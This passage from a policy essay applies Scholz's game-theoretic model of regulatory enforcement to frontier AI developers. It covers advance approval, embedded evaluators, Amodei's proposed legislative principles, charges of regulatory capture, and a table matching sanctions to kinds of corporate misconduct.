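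A single defection could also cause irreversible harm, and this is the most serious objection to starting with cooperation. Under tit for tat, an evasive firm will exploit the regulator once. That is tolerable if the result is 50 tons of pollution, but nobody can punish a developer effectively after its model has helped someone start a pandemic. The regulator should therefore require advance approval for the few most dangerous steps, such as releasing a model that can help design biological weapons. It can still be flexible about the rest, including how a developer runs tests and repairs faults. Advance approval will delay some safe models, and officials with little expertise will sometimes block the wrong ones, so the list of steps that need it should be short.

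Officials who know less than the company may also confuse mistakes with cheating. Punishing an honest mistake gives the company less reason to cooperate next time, while excusing cheating rewards it. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. If so, officials could require the developer to explain its safety case and have outside evaluators look for flaws in it.

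In Scholz's model, part of a firm's reward for cooperating is freedom from close supervision. If officials get better at monitoring cooperative firms but not evasive ones, cooperating becomes less attractive. In one of his examples, a modest improvement of this kind raises the lowest *w* at which firms cooperate from 0.67 to 0.92. Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in voluntarily, and they will have less reason to continue if their rivals avoid the same scrutiny. This is a strong argument for requiring evaluators at every frontier developer.

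Some sanctions are too drastic to be credible. Prosecutors found that Boeing had broken its 2021 agreement and still settled without a conviction, and a government that sees its AI companies as national assets may hesitate in the same way. In Scholz's model, though, the maximum penalty matters less than how differently officials treat cooperative and evasive firms. In one example, the lowest *w* falls from 0.67 to 0.24 when firms facing a $1,000 sanction can get $150 off for complying and $450 off when officials are flexible. Raising the $1,000 sanction for every firm would not change the lowest *w*. A regulator therefore needs sanctions it can use repeatedly, such as a longer wait before release or a limit on how many customers may use a model.

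The company also needs a fair way to contest these sanctions, because a developer that expects arbitrary punishment whatever it does has little reason to comply. In a commentary on the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bipartisan House bill, the legal research institute LawAI objects to officials using legally doubtful powers that were not designed for frontier AI, without due process for the affected company.

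### What the main proposals would add

Schuett and colleagues would start with broad principles, such as a duty to develop models safely, and close oversight of how developers follow them. Regulators would add more specific rules as they gained expertise. Until then, officials and developers would have to keep discussing what the principles require, which suits flexible enforcement in Scholz's game. Strict enforcement would be harder, because it is difficult to prove that a company broke a vague principle. Some duties should therefore be precise from the start, especially duties to report incidents and answer questions truthfully.

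*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes improving what officials know by having developers report incidents, dangerous capabilities and near misses to government, other developers and independent experts. Only the government would receive commercially sensitive details about how a company builds its models. A developer would get other companies' safety information only if it contributed its own. This would give developers a reason to report besides avoiding fines, although a company far ahead of its rivals may think it has little to learn from them. Officials would still need to protect those who report honestly from penalties, as the FAA does.

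A regulator can also make compliance more profitable, for example by reviewing a careful developer's models faster. In the race example with slow detection, suppose this reward raises the developer's earnings for complying from 3 to 4. The lowest *w* at which a developer complies falls from 0.87 to 0.79, just enough for the ordinary company to comply. But if a developer that cheats undetected also collects the reward, the threshold falls only to 0.82 and the company still cheats. Officials should therefore reward results they can verify, such as a safeguard that withstands outside attack, rather than the length of a safety report.

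In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose that the government set safety goals, license private regulators to meet them, and require each developer to hire one to oversee it. Private regulators could pay enough to attract experts and could invent better tests. But a developer would be tempted to hire the most lenient one, and with so few developers, losing a single client could ruin a private regulator. The government could assign regulators to developers, but that would remove much of the competition that makes the idea attractive. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has an interest in the outcome.

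### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

The most ambitious proposal comes from Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sets out five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarizes them:

- Developers would assess the risks of a frontier model whenever they begin training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
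- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block a release or a training run.
- Every frontier developer would have to give embedded evaluators roughly the same access as employees.
- A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement.
- The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei argues that companies cannot regulate themselves because "the defection of one company" could endanger the public. His plan addresses several weaknesses in Scholz's game. Embedded evaluators would speed up detection, and the power to block a training run would let officials act before a model does harm. Because the duties would apply to every developer, careful companies would worry less about falling behind careless ones.

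The speed limit might be a waiting period before a much more capable model can help build its successor. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) puts Amodei's suggested wait at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which could grow longer, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). Fourteen days may be enough to repeat some tests, but not for an outside review like METR's.

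Michael Parekh (2026), a newsletter writer, thinks the power to stop training is the essay's most far-reaching idea and describes it in *AI* as close to a license to train. He notes that an essay OpenAI's leaders published the same day also called for limits on AI capabilities but named no government role or means of enforcement. Under Scholz's assumptions, a promise with no punishment behind it would have no effect.

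VandeHei and Allen report that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Some supporters of regulation have a similar worry. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) calls it foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

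The charge has some merit. Amodei's rules could protect Anthropic's lead, particularly if smaller companies could not afford the testing. An agency that needs experts will also be tempted to hire them from the companies it oversees. But a waiting period for the most capable models would mostly delay the leading companies. According to Parekh, Amodei would also let states go further than federal law in most areas, and would not protect companies from liability just for following the rules. A company trying to capture its regulator would more likely ask for federal limits on state law and for protection from liability if it complied.

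*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks prefers to discipline developers through product liability. Courts are harder for an industry to capture than a small agency is. But courts usually impose liability after the harm, often years later, so it has the same weakness as slow detection in the game.

Scholz's pollution example provides a test of whether a regulator has been captured in its enforcement. If the agency values industry support for being flexible more than removing 25 tons of pollution, it will be flexible whatever the firm does, and the firm can evade in every round. Scholz notes that pressure from the other side can make an agency strict with everyone, which also removes the reason to cooperate. An elected attorney general who gains votes by suing AI companies has this problem. The public can judge both kinds of official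 by whether they treat a developer differently after it changes its behavior.

Congress may not pass Amodei's plan soon. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, but the public affairs professor Steven Cohen told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation. So officials will have to apply most of these ideas with the powers they already have.

### Matching the response to the violation

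Regulators can decide in advance how to respond to different kinds of misconduct, and tell developers what to expect. The examples below build on the invented case of a biological weapons filter that fails for a weekend, which the developer must report within 15 days:

| Conduct | Example | First response | Way back to good standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The filter fails despite proper testing, and the company reports it on time | Repair plan, no penalty | Officials confirm that the repair works |
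| Late reporting | The company reports the failure on day 40 | Public disapproval and a fine that grows with the delay | A new reporting procedure passes an audit |
| Concealment | The company knowingly leaves the failure out of its answer to an information request | Investigation, a large penalty and no leniency | Full disclosure, loss of any gain, and a period of close inspection |
| Repeated breach | The company again fails to make a repair it promised | Limits on training or release, with rising fines | Evaluators whom the company did not choose confirm the repair |

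These responses address fault, and officials have to deal with danger separately. If an honest error leaves a model able to help with biological weapons, they should suspend the model immediately, even though the company is not at fault. They should also say publicly that the suspension is a precaution. Otherwise other companies will conclude that regulators punish prompt reporting by shutting products down.

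The penalty for concealing a failure needs to be well above the penalty for reporting it late. In the disclosure model, if the penalty for late reporting is 20 and the chance of discovery is 30 percent, the penalty for concealment has to exceed 67 before a company can expect a smaller penalty from reporting. If a regulator treats every missed deadline as a cover-up, a company that is one day late has a reason never to report.

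It will often be hard to tell disorganization from concealment. Officials can ask when the first manager learned of the incident, whether anyone told staff not to write about it, and whether the company came forward before outsiders found it. It also helps to question the company directly, because one that was merely disorganized can answer truthfully. On the public evidence, OpenAI's silence about the German wiki falls somewhere between the two.

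When only a few employees concealed an incident, officials should find out whether senior managers knew about the concealment or had made it dangerous for employees to report honestly. If neither is true, and the managers then investigated and disclosed everything themselves, the company deserves a smaller penalty than one whose executives ordered the concealment. The employees who lied still deserve punishment.

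After a repeated breach, officials should stop accepting the company's promises as a reason to reduce its penalty. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed fines that depend on a company's global annual revenue and rise with repeated violations, according to Quartz (2026). Tying fines to revenue would help with very large companies, for which a fixed fine soon becomes a minor expense. But a developer that expects to beat its competitors may willingly pay even a large fine, so limits on training or release are probably the stronger sanction. These limits should last long enough to cancel the lead the company gained by cheating, and end when it has corrected the breach.
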